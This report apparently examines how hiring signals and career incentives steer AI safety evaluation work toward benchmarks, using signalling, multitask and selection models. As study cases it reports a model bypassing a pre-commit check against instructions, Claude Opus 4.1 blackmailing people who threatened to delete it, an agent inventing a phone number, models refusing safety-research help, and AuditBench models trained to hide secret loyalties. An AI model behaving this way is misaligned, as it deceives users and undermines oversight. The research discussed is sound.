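# How career incentives and hiring signals shape which AI safety evaluations get built

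## Safety evaluations, the people who build them, and the claim about careers

An AI safety evaluation, or "eval", is a test or study meant to show whether an AI system can or will do harm. AI companies run evaluations before they release a model, governments use the results to make policy, and independent groups run their own. Some companies have adopted responsible scaling policies, which limit what they may do with a model according to how dangerous it is. Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024) points out that these policies depend on evaluations.

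The people who build evaluations also need jobs. Employers cannot observe how a candidate thinks over a year, so they judge candidates partly by visible work, such as a published paper, a benchmark that other people use, or code that a well-known project accepted. Hiring this way may push the field towards tests with a headline number and away from slower study of how models behave.

### Benchmarks and open-ended investigation

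Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, defines evals as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". Some of these are capabilities (what a model can do) and others are propensities (what it tends to do). For example, a model might be able to help someone build a bomb but refuse every time.

Beyond this, the vocabulary is loose. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Apollo Research complained of a lack of authoritative definitions. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, uses "evaluation" for the whole process of measuring a model, including the test conditions and the grading, and treats the benchmark as one part of that process. In this report, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule that gives each model a number. An open-ended investigation is a study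 of a model's behaviour in which the questions and methods change as findings come in. Researchers often report it in prose.

Benchmarks and investigations differ mostly in effort and speed. Anyone can run a good benchmark automatically and cheaply and get a number almost at once, while an investigation may take several researchers many months of probing a model by hand. Their purposes also differ, though less consistently. Benchmarks often track early signs of properties that researchers expect in future models, while investigations more often test whether a particular model is dangerous now.

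Designing a benchmark and looking for a dangerous behaviour call for opposite habits. Apollo Research advises benchmark designers to interact with the model as little as possible while they write the test, so that they don't fit it to one model's quirks. Someone looking for the behaviour instead tries many inputs and follows up on anything odd.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluations into five levels. The first and simplest is a single question with a single answer, and the second is open-ended chat. The third and fourth are benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. Third-level benchmarks record only the outcome, while at the fourth level researchers also read the logs. The fifth level is what the paper calls open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few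 long tasks in a real setting. People may step in to help, and the main result is a close reading of what the agent did.

In the first trial Kapoor and colleagues ran themselves, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. A pass/fail score would have recorded a success. The logs showed that the agent had also made up a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. Kapoor and colleagues are writing about capabilities, but this is a small finding about safety that nobody had set out to test for.

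The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, uses "open-ended evaluation" for a test whose questions have many acceptable answers, with a grader marking the answers against a rubric. The term is easy to misread, because such a test is still a benchmark in the sense used here if its questions and rubric are fixed.

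### A refusal benchmark beside an investigation

To measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests, a builder might collect a few hundred such requests, sort them by type of harm, send each one to every model under the same settings, and score the replies. The builder can search the replies for typical refusal phrases or have a second language model judge them. If a language model is the judge, the builder should have people label a sample of the replies and check that the judge agrees with them. Each tested model's score is the share of requests it refused.

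*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to find out why a model did something alarming, describes a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Researchers gave the model a small task in a software library: install an automatic check that runs before each commit, add a marker file, and commit the file. The library already contained many errors that the check catches, so the check blocked the commit. The model could either fix all the errors or bypass the check, against its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

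A benchmark would have reported only the 13% figure. The researchers looked for the cause, starting with the model's written reasoning, where they found remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. This suggested laziness, in which case fewer errors should lead to fewer workarounds, and the rate did fall smoothly as the number of errors went down. If the model had instead misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when asked about the case in the third person, but it never did.

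They then tested whether Kimi knew that its user would object. They let it choose how broad a review its work should get, reasoning that a model with something to hide would pick a narrow one. Kimi did not pick the narrow review more often after a workaround than after honest work. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, in the sense of the model knowingly going against its user's wishes. They added that they could easily be wrong, since the model might have recognised the test or been confused by it.

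| | Refusal benchmark | Investigation of one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it produces | Prompts, scoring code and a percentage for each model | An explanation, the experiments behind it and a statement of remaining doubt |
| How long it takes | Days to months to build, depending on the care taken; hours to run on a new model | Weeks or months for one behaviour, with much of the work to repeat for the next model |
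| What a stranger can judge quickly | Whether the code runs, whether the number comes out the same, which model scores higher | Whether the write-up is clear; judging the conclusion means working through the experiments |

A model that refused everything, including innocent questions about chemistry, would get a perfect score on the benchmark. The benchmark's requests may also look nothing like what a determined criminal would send. These are problems of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and someone who sees only the score cannot detect them. The score may also quickly stop being informative. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that benchmarks take so long to create that they risk saturation before their builders finish, meaning that the leading models all score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

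Investigations also produce numbers, but researchers use them to work out a model's motives rather than to grade it. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked a later Kimi model to polish a funding email for a company whose files revealed that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model disclosed the problem to the investors in 65% of runs. The rate fell to 0% when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, and to 35% when they removed only the ethically charged content. When they changed the email's recipient, the rate ranged from 11% for landlords to 88% for the company's board. Readers of the very long write-up have to decide whether each edit changed only what the researchers intended, a difficulty that Aditya and Gerson raise themselves.

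The extra work can reverse the meaning of a score. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, Hopman and colleagues studied a test in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when the researchers removed one line of the prompt, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its goals. An outsider who saw only the 86% figure would have read it as a sign of a strong drive for self-preservation.

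OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how long it can take to find the cause of a harmless quirk, in this case a growing habit of mentioning goblins. No eval had flagged the habit. Staff first measured it in November 2025, after users complained about the model's tone, but did not pursue it. They returned to it when a later model mentioned goblins more often, and traced it to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and published its account at the end of April. Presumably nobody worked on the problem full-time for those five months, but staff could not have planned when they would find the cause.

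Some researchers are trying to measure how well investigation methods work. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, and not to confess to them. Since the researchers know what they planted, they can check whether an auditing technique finds it. Nobody knows the right answer in advance for a naturally occurring behaviour like Kimi's, so *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating such behaviours, relies on separate experiments that support the same conclusion.

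### Who does the work, and how they get in

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own evaluation staff, and so do governments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links bodies from nine countries and the European Union, including Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help, and it ended by inviting readers to apply for a job on the team. Independent evaluators include the nonprofit METR and commercial firms such as Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic to have Claude run a small office shop. Universities also contribute, often jointly with the other groups. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, come from Princeton, Stanford, UK AISI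 and Microsoft Research, among other places.

There is no standard qualification. Apollo Research's guide suggests working as a research assistant, turning a thesis into a publication, doing a doctorate, or joining a fellowship like MATS. Fellowships are temporary, mentored research placements that many people use to enter AI safety work. They select their applicants too, so what counts as evidence of skill matters well before the first job. Other people take courses or contribute to open-source software such as Inspect, a toolkit from UK AISI that comes with many public benchmarks.

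Apollo Research tells newcomers that evals need less background knowledge than many other fields and that the quickest way in is to measure something and iterate. It suggests playing around with a model first, then formalising the procedure, looking for its weaknesses and refining it until it is "sound and usable". A beginner who follows this advice ends up with something close to a benchmark before any employer has looked at the work. At least part of the tendency to build benchmarks may therefore come from ordinary good method rather than career incentives.

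### The claim in three links

The claim about careers is easier to assess in pieces:

1. Employers reward legible results, meaning outputs that an outsider can judge quickly, such as a score, a paper or a merged code contribution.
2. Builders respond to that reward when they choose what to work on.
3. Their response changes which evaluations exist.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. The first is about hiring signals, which are the observable things an employer uses to guess how good a candidate is. A widely used benchmark is one example. But an employer can also ask for a calibrated reference, which is a recommendation from someone whose standards it already knows, or run a work trial, which is a short period of real or realistic work. If employers base most decisions on references and trials, a legible portfolio might get a candidate an interview and little else.

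The second link fails if builders choose projects on other grounds, such as what a mentor suggests or what they think is dangerous. Aditya and Gerson did their investigations during a MATS fellowship, when career pressure would be expected to be strong, and produced a report with no headline score. One project is little evidence about the field, but it rules out the crudest version of the claim. However, *Model Incrimination* went on to ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, and a conference paper is a legible result. A builder can therefore respond to the reward for legibility without building a benchmark, provided the investigation leads to something publishable.

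The third link is probably the hardest to establish, because a field full of benchmarks could have other causes. The main alternative explanation is that the funders, companies and regulators who buy evaluations want numbers, and would get them whatever the builders' career incentives were. Convenience also matters. The International Network's guide warns that the decision to automate grading can itself create "selection pressure" towards things a machine can score. Counting benchmarks can't separate these causes. It would be better to compare builders who need their next job with similar builders who don't, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or a test of all three links together.

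### What legible results are good for

Even if all three links hold, the field isn't necessarily worse off, because a result that is easy for an employer to judge is also easier for everyone else to check. A simple test with a fixed scoring rule gives its author far fewer choices to adjust until the preferred answer comes out than a long investigation does. This matters most when a company might have to hold back a model because of the result, since the verdict shouldn't depend on whether the auditor trusts the company.

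Benchmarks also allow comparison. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ by more than two different agents do. They also concede that these evaluations are hard to reproduce and often reported only by the people who ran them. A shared benchmark gives competing groups the same target, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho's view that this has been the "secret sauce" of machine learning's progress. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, while noting that such benchmarks cannot meet every aim.

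Job seekers benefit too. References favour people who already know someone employers trust. A candidate who has no famous supervisor and lives far from any AI company can still publish a benchmark, and an employer can run it the same day.

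## Economic models of signalling and measured work

An employer can run a stranger's benchmark the day it arrives, but what the employer learns about the stranger depends on who else could have built it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) models an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them and has to judge by visible characteristics. Spence calls characteristics that applicants can change, such as education, signals, and those they cannot, such as sex, indices. Acquiring a signal takes time, money or effort, and applicants do it when the better wage is worth more to them than what they give up. A signal can separate able applicants from less able ones only if the able ones can acquire it with less of these. Otherwise everyone makes the same choice and the employer cannot tell them apart.

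### What a benchmark paper can signal

Suppose a benchmark paper takes a strong candidate two months to write and a weak candidate five, and both would work up to four months to get the job. If the employer hires only people who have written such a paper, only the strong candidate will find it worth writing. The employer finds that its recruits are good and has no reason to change the rule. Spence calls a situation like this, in which hiring keeps confirming the employer's beliefs, a signalling equilibrium.

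If coding agents cut the time needed to write the paper to one month for the strong candidate and two for the weak one, the job is worth the effort to both. Both write the paper, so the employer can't use it to tell them apart. The strong candidate still works twice as fast, but the signal only works if writing the paper takes the weak candidate more effort than the job is worth.

The employer could require more papers. Two would take the weak candidate four months, which is exactly what the job is worth to them, so the employer would have to ask for three to be sure of deterring them. Only the strong candidate would write three, but this would take three months instead of the original two, even though each paper now takes less time.

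The employer could also keep asking for one paper out of habit. Spence shows that a job requirement can be stable even if it carries no information. If employers assume that anyone without a paper is weak, everyone writes one, and employers never meet a good candidate without a paper who might change their minds. Signalling can leave everyone worse off even when it does carry information. In Spence's example, half the workers produce 1 and half produce 2, so an employer who couldn't tell them apart would pay everyone 1.5. With signalling, the able workers earn 2 but always spend more than 0.5 on the education that proves their ability, which leaves them with less than 1.5, and the other workers earn only 1.

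In Spence's example, education adds nothing to what a worker can do. A benchmark is more useful, because other people can run it and its builder learns from making it. Spence also allows for productive signals, but points out that if a signal is useful enough in itself, everyone will acquire it and it will stop distinguishing people.

Nothing in the model favours benchmarks over investigations. An investigation might even be the better signal, because a good one may be much harder for a weak candidate to fake. But this only helps if the employer can recognise a good investigation. If the employer only skims, a weak candidate needs only an investigation that looks good, and may be able to produce one with little effort.

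Employers often also have direct but imperfect information about workers, from sources such as references and work trials. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) studies a version of Spence's model in which firms have this kind of information and some firms know more than others.

Employers may also set different bars for equally able people. Spence shows that they could settle on requiring 1.1 units of education from one sex and 1.9 from the other, even if men and women had the same mix of abilities and education costs. Experience would confirm employers' beliefs about both standards, because in each group the people who met the standard would be more productive than those who fell short. Similarly, a graduate of a well-known fellowship might need one paper where an unknown applicant of the same ability needs three.

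### Dividing time between scored and unscored work

Spence's applicants decide only how much of a signal to acquire, but evaluation builders also have to divide their time between kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies workers with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure well. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, whether this happens depends on how effort on one task changes the burden of putting more effort into the other.

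A simplified version applies to someone who builds evaluations. Let t₁ be effort on scored evaluations and t₂ effort on investigation, with rewards of b and g per unit. The reward for investigation might come from interest in the work or from the references it leads to. The builder's disutility from effort is (t₁² + t₂²)/2 + k·t₁·t₂. If k is positive, more of one kind of work makes the other harder, for instance because both tire the same person. If k is negative, each kind makes the other easier. The derivation requires k to be between −1 and 1.

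The builder adds effort of each kind until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

b = t₁ + k·t₂

g = t₂ + k·t₁

The first equation gives t₁ = b − k·t₂. Putting this into the second gives g = t₂ + kb − k²·t₂, and therefore

t₂ = (g − kb)/(1 − k²).

With g = 1, raising b from 1 to 1.5 has opposite effects depending on the sign of k:

| k | b | Scored work (t₁) | Investigation (t₂) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
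| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When k is 0.5, the larger reward halves the amount of investigation. Total effort rises, so an employer who looks only at scores would think the reward had worked. At b = 2, the builder stops investigating. When k is −0.5, the same reward increases both investigation and work on scores.

In the formula, investigation depends on g − kb, so if k is 0.5 and b rises by 0.5, raising g by 0.25 returns investigation to its previous level. Mentors could therefore offset a fashion for benchmarks by writing strong references for careful investigators, even if the fashion continues.

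It is unclear whether k is positive or negative for evaluation work. Two things suggest it is positive: a builder's time is limited, and designing benchmarks takes opposite habits from looking for odd behaviour. But in the study of Kimi K2 Thinking, researchers relied on measured rates to test their explanations, so scored tests can help an investigation. Someone who has read hundreds of logs also probably writes better benchmark tasks. k may be negative over a whole career but positive in the last month before an application deadline.

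Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive how strongly an employer should reward the measurable task. With the costs above, and a builder who would do some of both kinds of work anyway, the best reward is proportional to B₁ − k·B₂, where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more scored work and B₂ is the value of a little more investigation. With k = 0.5, the best reward falls to zero once a little more investigation is worth twice as much as a little more scored work, even if the scores are perfectly accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage.

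Their other remedy is to give one employee the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak rewards. An evaluation team could do this by hiring benchmark engineers and investigators separately, if the two kinds of work can be cleanly separated. Neither remedy changes job seekers' incentives much, because no single employer sets b for them. If one lab ignores benchmark papers but ten others still count them, candidates will keep writing them.

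Some evidence from ordinary firms fits the theory. For example, electronics companies tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent representatives where they found individual sales hard to measure. But this is evidence about how firms organise work and doesn't show how far workers shift their effort when rewards change.

### Why the pull may weaken with seniority

For someone without a job, b comes mostly from what future employers will think. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) models this motive, which economists call career concerns. A worker's output in each period is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody, including the worker, knows the worker's talent exactly. Employers see the output, revise their estimate of the talent, and set the next wage accordingly. Workers therefore have a reason to work hard even without a bonus, because higher output raises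 employers' estimate of their talent and so their next wage.

Each new piece of output matters less as the record grows. If employers' initial information about a worker is as precise as one piece of output, the first piece makes up half of their revised estimate, the second a third and the tenth an eleventh. Effort is therefore highest at the start of a career and then declines. Employers expect newcomers to work hard and allow for it when judging talent, so a newcomer who worked less hard would look untalented. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in Holmstrom's paper and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same. Holmstrom cites one study in which younger people seemed more productive than older people in similar jobs, but grants that its evidence was not overwhelming.

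If papers and scores are the output employers see, b is large for someone seeking a first job and small for someone whose work employers have known for ten years. As people become established, they should move towards investigation if k is positive, and do less of both investigation and measured work if k is negative.

The decline in effort also depends on talent staying fixed. When Holmstrom lets talent drift over time, old output predicts current talent less well, and effort settles above zero. This case may be more realistic for AI evaluation, because skill at testing chatbots may not carry over to testing agents. Even senior builders may therefore have to keep proving themselves.

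Holmstrom also considers which projects people propose. In one example, a manager decides whether to suggest an investment whose outcome will change the firm's opinion of the manager's talent. A risk-averse manager would rather suggest nothing and claim that no good opportunity came up. An investigation that could take months and find nothing is a similar gamble, while a benchmark almost always yields a table of scores. However, Holmstrom notes that this aversion may be weaker if rewards rise steeply with talent. If one celebrated discovery can make a career, an ambitious newcomer may be better off taking the gamble.

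### Selection without strategy

In the models above, people choose their work with rewards in mind. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, show that a field can drift towards weak methods even if nobody chooses their work this way. If they are right, careers can shape which safety evaluations get built even if the people building them don't respond to hiring at all, as long as employers keep the people whose habits happen to produce visible results and newcomers learn from those people.

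Their simulation has 100 honest labs testing hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each lab has an effort level between 1 and 100, and more effort means fewer false positives but slower work. Labs can publish a new finding only if it is positive. After every round, one of the older labs closes and a new lab copies the methods of a highly successful one, sometimes with small random changes.

The labs start at an effort of 75, which gives them a false-positive rate of 5%. Once effort can change, it falls towards the minimum, and the paper's formulas show why. A lab at minimum effort wrongly confirms 67% of the false hypotheses it tests. It also runs more studies and gets a positive result from most of them, so it publishes nearly nine times as many new findings as a lab at the starting effort. About 88% of its new findings are false, compared with 36% for a lab at the starting effort.

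Smaldino and McElreath then made replication common in their model. In the most extreme runs, half of all studies were replications, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the value of a publication. Effort fell more slowly but still fell to its minimum. With enough replication, careful labs can do better than careless ones on average. But the best performers are careless labs that nobody caught, and new labs copy them.

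Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and got the same results with one exception. When labs' replication rates could evolve, nearly all studies became replications for a time, before careless new research took over. A coding error had hidden this in the original. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction, which left their conclusions unchanged.

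It is less clear how well the argument carries over to evaluations. The simulated labs produce false findings, whereas the worry about benchmarks is that they measure the wrong thing. The closest equivalent to a false finding is probably a benchmark with poor construct validity, which is quicker to build than a good one and looks similar from outside. Smaldino and McElreath expect their result to hold if either negative results are harder to publish or lower effort speeds up output. Lower effort seems likely to speed up benchmark production, but negative results may not be harder to publish, given that UK AISI published an investigation that found no sabotage.

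Speed is a bigger problem for the analogy. The simulation ran for a million rounds, or about ten thousand times the expected life of a lab, while AI safety evaluation has had perhaps one or two generations of researchers. The simulation is slow partly because its random changes are small, but even so, blind selection can't have done much in the field yet. Smaldino and McElreath point out that deliberately copying successful people would make the process faster. If careers have already shaped the field, most of the effect probably came from people choosing or imitating on purpose.

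The result can also reverse. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) models labs that use effort both to choose better hypotheses and to test them. Effort collapsed when every available hypothesis had a 1% chance of being true, and also when every one had a 25% chance. But when labs could move from the 1% hypotheses to the 25% ones by working harder, high effort became stable. A lab that cut corners would test more false hypotheses, and because it still tested them fairly carefully, it would have fewer positive results to publish. Low effort remained possible too, so the outcome can depend on a field's initial level of effort.

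Evaluation work could plausibly meet this condition. A builder who has spent months watching how models misbehave should be better at guessing which tests will find something. If so, careful people would also be the ones with striking results, and hiring on results would favour them.

Rewarding negative results, which the original simulation treated as unpublishable, might also slow the decline. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, ask how common or prestigious such publications would have to be to have this effect. They note the spread of registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. An evaluation conference could accept investigations in the same way.

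### When the judges stop looking closely

The employers in these models don't become more or less careful in response to what candidates send them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) studies AI-written papers and automated peer review, and models a community in which the judges adapt too. It cites an experiment in which language models acting as reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%.

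Authors in the model choose between exploratory research and work designed to get accepted. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and a quick judgement based on surface signs of quality. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, and these rates are reversed for quick reviewers. An author gains 1 from an accepted paper, but loses 0.2 by producing an exploratory paper or 0.1 by producing an acceptance-oriented one.

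If all reviewers are careful, exploratory authors gain 0.45 on average and acceptance-oriented authors gain 0.35. If all reviewers are quick, exploratory authors gain 0.25 and acceptance-oriented authors gain 0.55. Authors switch to acceptance-oriented work once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. Reviewers switch to quick judgements once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work, because that work adds to the reviewers' load. The community therefore ends up in one of two stable states, depending on where it starts and how fast each side adapts.

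The careful and quick states both have a 65% acceptance rate, so counting papers would not reveal the difference. The average scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the careful state and 0.39 in the quick one, but this gap comes from assuming that an accepted acceptance-oriented paper is worth 60% as much as an exploratory one. When Liu and colleagues set its worth at 120% instead, the quick state had the higher value, at 0.78, and everyone behaved as before. All the numbers are illustrative, and the model can't show which kind of work is better.

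The example with coding agents is more worrying when employers take the place of reviewers in the model. Employers would receive many quickly produced benchmark papers and read each one less carefully, which would make such papers a better choice for candidates. Output per person also matters. If acceptance-oriented authors can write two papers in the time an exploratory author needs for one, they gain 0.70 while the exploratory author gains 0.45, even when every reviewer is careful, and the careful state is no longer stable.

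Liu and colleagues find that outside help can reverse the slide. With their numbers, either guaranteeing careful assessment for more than 75% of submissions or rewarding reviewers enough for care is sufficient. A temporary reward also works if it lasts until enough submitters and reviewers have changed their behaviour. The slide doesn't begin if extra submissions don't make careful reading less attractive. AI tools that helped employers check a benchmark's tasks and grading could have that effect.

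### Predictions for evaluation work

These are the main predictions, with the conditions that would reverse them or make them fail:

| Mechanism | Prediction for evaluation work | When it reverses or fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signalling | As benchmarks get cheaper to build, employers learn less from one and ask for more of them | Employers can tell a good benchmark from a hasty one, or rely on trials and references |
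| Measured and unmeasured work | Larger rewards for scores reduce investigation | The two kinds of work help each other, or rewards for investigation rise too |
| Career concerns | Newcomers produce the most visible work, and the pull weakens with seniority | Skills date so quickly that employers have to keep reassessing everyone |
| Risk to reputation | Newcomers avoid investigations that may find nothing | One striking discovery is worth far more than several solid papers |
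| Selection | Quick methods spread through training and imitation, without anyone intending it | Careful work also leads builders to better questions |
| Feedback from judges | More submissions lead to shallower reading, which leads to more quick work | Checking gets cheaper as fast as production does, or someone pays for careful reading |

The mechanisms also imply different behaviour after a builder gets a secure job. If builders chose benchmarks to advance their careers, and k is positive, they should now do more investigation. If they were instead selected for habits they already had, they should keep building the same kind of benchmark, because they were never doing it to get hired.

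## Experiments on how rewards steer research

If people do visible work partly to get hired, they should do less of it once they have a job. *What Makes Geeks Tick?*, by the economists Xu, Nian and Cabral, tests this on Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers. Its users answer strangers' questions for free and earn reputation points, which recruiters can see, when other users vote for what they write. The paper compares users' activity on the site before and after they found a new job.

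A new job takes up time, so a fall in activity alone would be weak evidence that users had been motivated by their careers. Xu and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design. They compared the change in activity that earns reputation on the site with the change in activity that doesn't, which should respond to everything except career incentives. Activity that earns reputation fell by 23.7%, while the other activity fell by 7.4%. If the 7.4% fall reflects how much busier users were, they had been doing roughly a sixth of their reputation-earning work with a job in mind.

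This reading assumes that a new job limits both kinds of activity equally. But writing a good answer may take a free half-hour, while smaller chores fit into a coffee break, so busy people might give up answering first. Xu and colleagues report evidence against this explanation, and against the possibility that the new jobs call for different skills. Their study still isn't an experiment, because nobody assigned the jobs at random. Users also kept up more than three quarters of their reputation-earning activity after they got the job. Some may have been thinking about their next job, but many presumably liked helping.

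### Pay schemes and exploration in the laboratory

The Stack Overflow users changed how much they did. Laboratory experiments make it easier to study whether rewards also change what people are willing to try. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) had people run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, participants chose a location, a recipe, a colour and a price, from more than six million combinations. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that worked in the business district and said he had never tried selling anywhere else. The best location was the school, but only with a very different recipe, so people who moved there without changing much else earned less than before.

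Ederer and Manso had 144 people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and randomly assigned them to three pay schemes. One group got a fixed wage, another got half of their profits from all 20 rounds, and the third had an "exploration contract" that paid half of their profits from the last ten rounds only, so early failures didn't reduce their pay. By the final round, about 80% of the exploration group were selling at the school, the most profitable location, compared with 60% of the fixed-wage group and 40% of those paid a share of profits throughout.

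People on the fixed wage also tried other locations, but less systematically. Only 55% of them kept careful notes, compared with 82% of those on the exploration contract. The evidence that a fixed wage beats ordinary performance pay is fairly weak, since a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in eleven. In the lemonade game, weak rewards encouraged exploration less than strong rewards that came late, which bears on Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken rewards where some of the work is hard to measure.

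Two further groups had the exploration contract, but the game ended after ten rounds for anyone who had earned less than 800 francs, the game's currency. People could earn enough by sticking to the old manager's recipe, and many did. In the first ten rounds they tried a new location 47% of the time, compared with 82% under the plain exploration contract. Only 45% of those who earned enough to continue ended up at the school. When Ederer and Manso promised 250 francs to anyone who fell short, that share rose to 65%.

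A short fellowship with an extension that depends on early output closely resembles the version with the bar, and guaranteed money between jobs resembles the 250-franc payment. The evidence that the payment helps is weaker than the evidence that the bar hurts. The percentages above leave out everyone who missed the bar. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after ten rounds, the benefit of the payment was no longer statistically significant, but the harm from the bar still was.

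People may have read their contract as a hint about how to play. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both the exploration contract and ordinary performance pay, then assigned each person one of them by die roll. The exploration contract still did better, by 69% to 39%.

They also ran a simpler game with 30 people, who could dig for gold on a mountain that paid out half the time or on one that was either rich or empty. When the second mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 of the 30 tried it first under the exploration contract, which tolerated failure, compared with nine under ordinary performance pay. But the exploration contract raised the employer's expected profit by less than 5%. When the chance was 5%, the employer did better with ordinary performance pay (about 76 versus 59), because most people on the exploration contract didn't dig in the first round.

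A deeper limitation is that the lemonade game measures success perfectly. A player who finds the school sees profits rise and earns more. Employers may struggle to value a discovery about why a model blackmailed its users, and the game has no equivalent. It tests whether people will take risks to get a better score, but not whether they will do work that has no score.

Huang, Jiang and Li registered a repeat of the study, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, 2025), with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026, and no results seem to be out.

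Matthewes, Nassar and Zihlmann (2021), in *Nudging innovation*, used the same game with 90 people, all on ordinary performance pay. Every three rounds until round 12, some had to report their profits and others had to describe their strategy, although nobody would look at the reports during the game. Both groups explored less than people who reported nothing. Matthewes and colleagues had expected this of profit reports, but they had expected describing a strategy to encourage exploration. They had planned for up to 180 people but stopped at 90, under a rule set in advance, because the effects were too small to be worth pursuing. At most, the study is weak evidence that a routine progress report with no consequences can make cautious people more cautious. They also point out that experiments on creativity, a related but different skill, have found only small differences between flat fees,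 payment by results and tournaments.

### Long grants for established scientists

The best evidence from real careers comes from biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research charity, typically appoints scientists for five years and renews most of them at least once. They can change projects freely, and those HHMI doesn't renew get two more years of funding while they look for other money. A typical grant from the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) is shorter, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure.

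*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who still needed outside grants, mostly from NIH. Removing people with no good match in the other group left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. The study gave more weight to the prize winners who had most resembled the HHMI scientists before the HHMI appointments.

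By this comparison, Azoulay and colleagues estimate that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, and the subjects of their papers changed more. The increase in failures is the most persuasive evidence that the appointment itself affected their research, because if HHMI were simply good at picking stars, its scientists should have had more successes without more failures.

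Other explanations remain. HHMI may be good at spotting people who were about to try something new anyway. It also pays generously, and its scientists published no more per dollar than those on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues argue that prestige accounts for little, since papers the scientists wrote before their appointment gained few extra citations from it. They can't fully separate the effects of patience and money, although extra money alone wouldn't obviously lead people to change subject.

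Two details make the study less encouraging for newcomers. HHMI's judges looked for a "big hit", meaning a widely cited paper that the candidate had written without their former mentor, so the scientists who got this freedom had already produced a result that a stranger can judge quickly. HHMI scientists also took four or five years to pull ahead, and for the first three the two groups published at about the same rate.

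Some researchers pursue risky projects even on short grants. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of his three proposed projects because they thought it almost certain to fail. He put nearly all his effort into that project, which led to his share of the 2007 Nobel Prize. But Capecchi later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly without good data in time. Most people in his position would probably have taken the advice, and nobody would have heard about those who ignored it and failed.

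### Racing to publish first

Rewarding researchers for being first can lower the quality of their work even when anyone can look that quality up. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records how closely each structure fits the experimental data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied the effect of competition using 20,434 of these structures, each the first of its kind.

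They first predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only what scientists knew about the protein beforehand. They then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of this prediction, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Rival teams raced for about 10% of the promising proteins and 6% of the unpromising ones. Teams finished the promising ones more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

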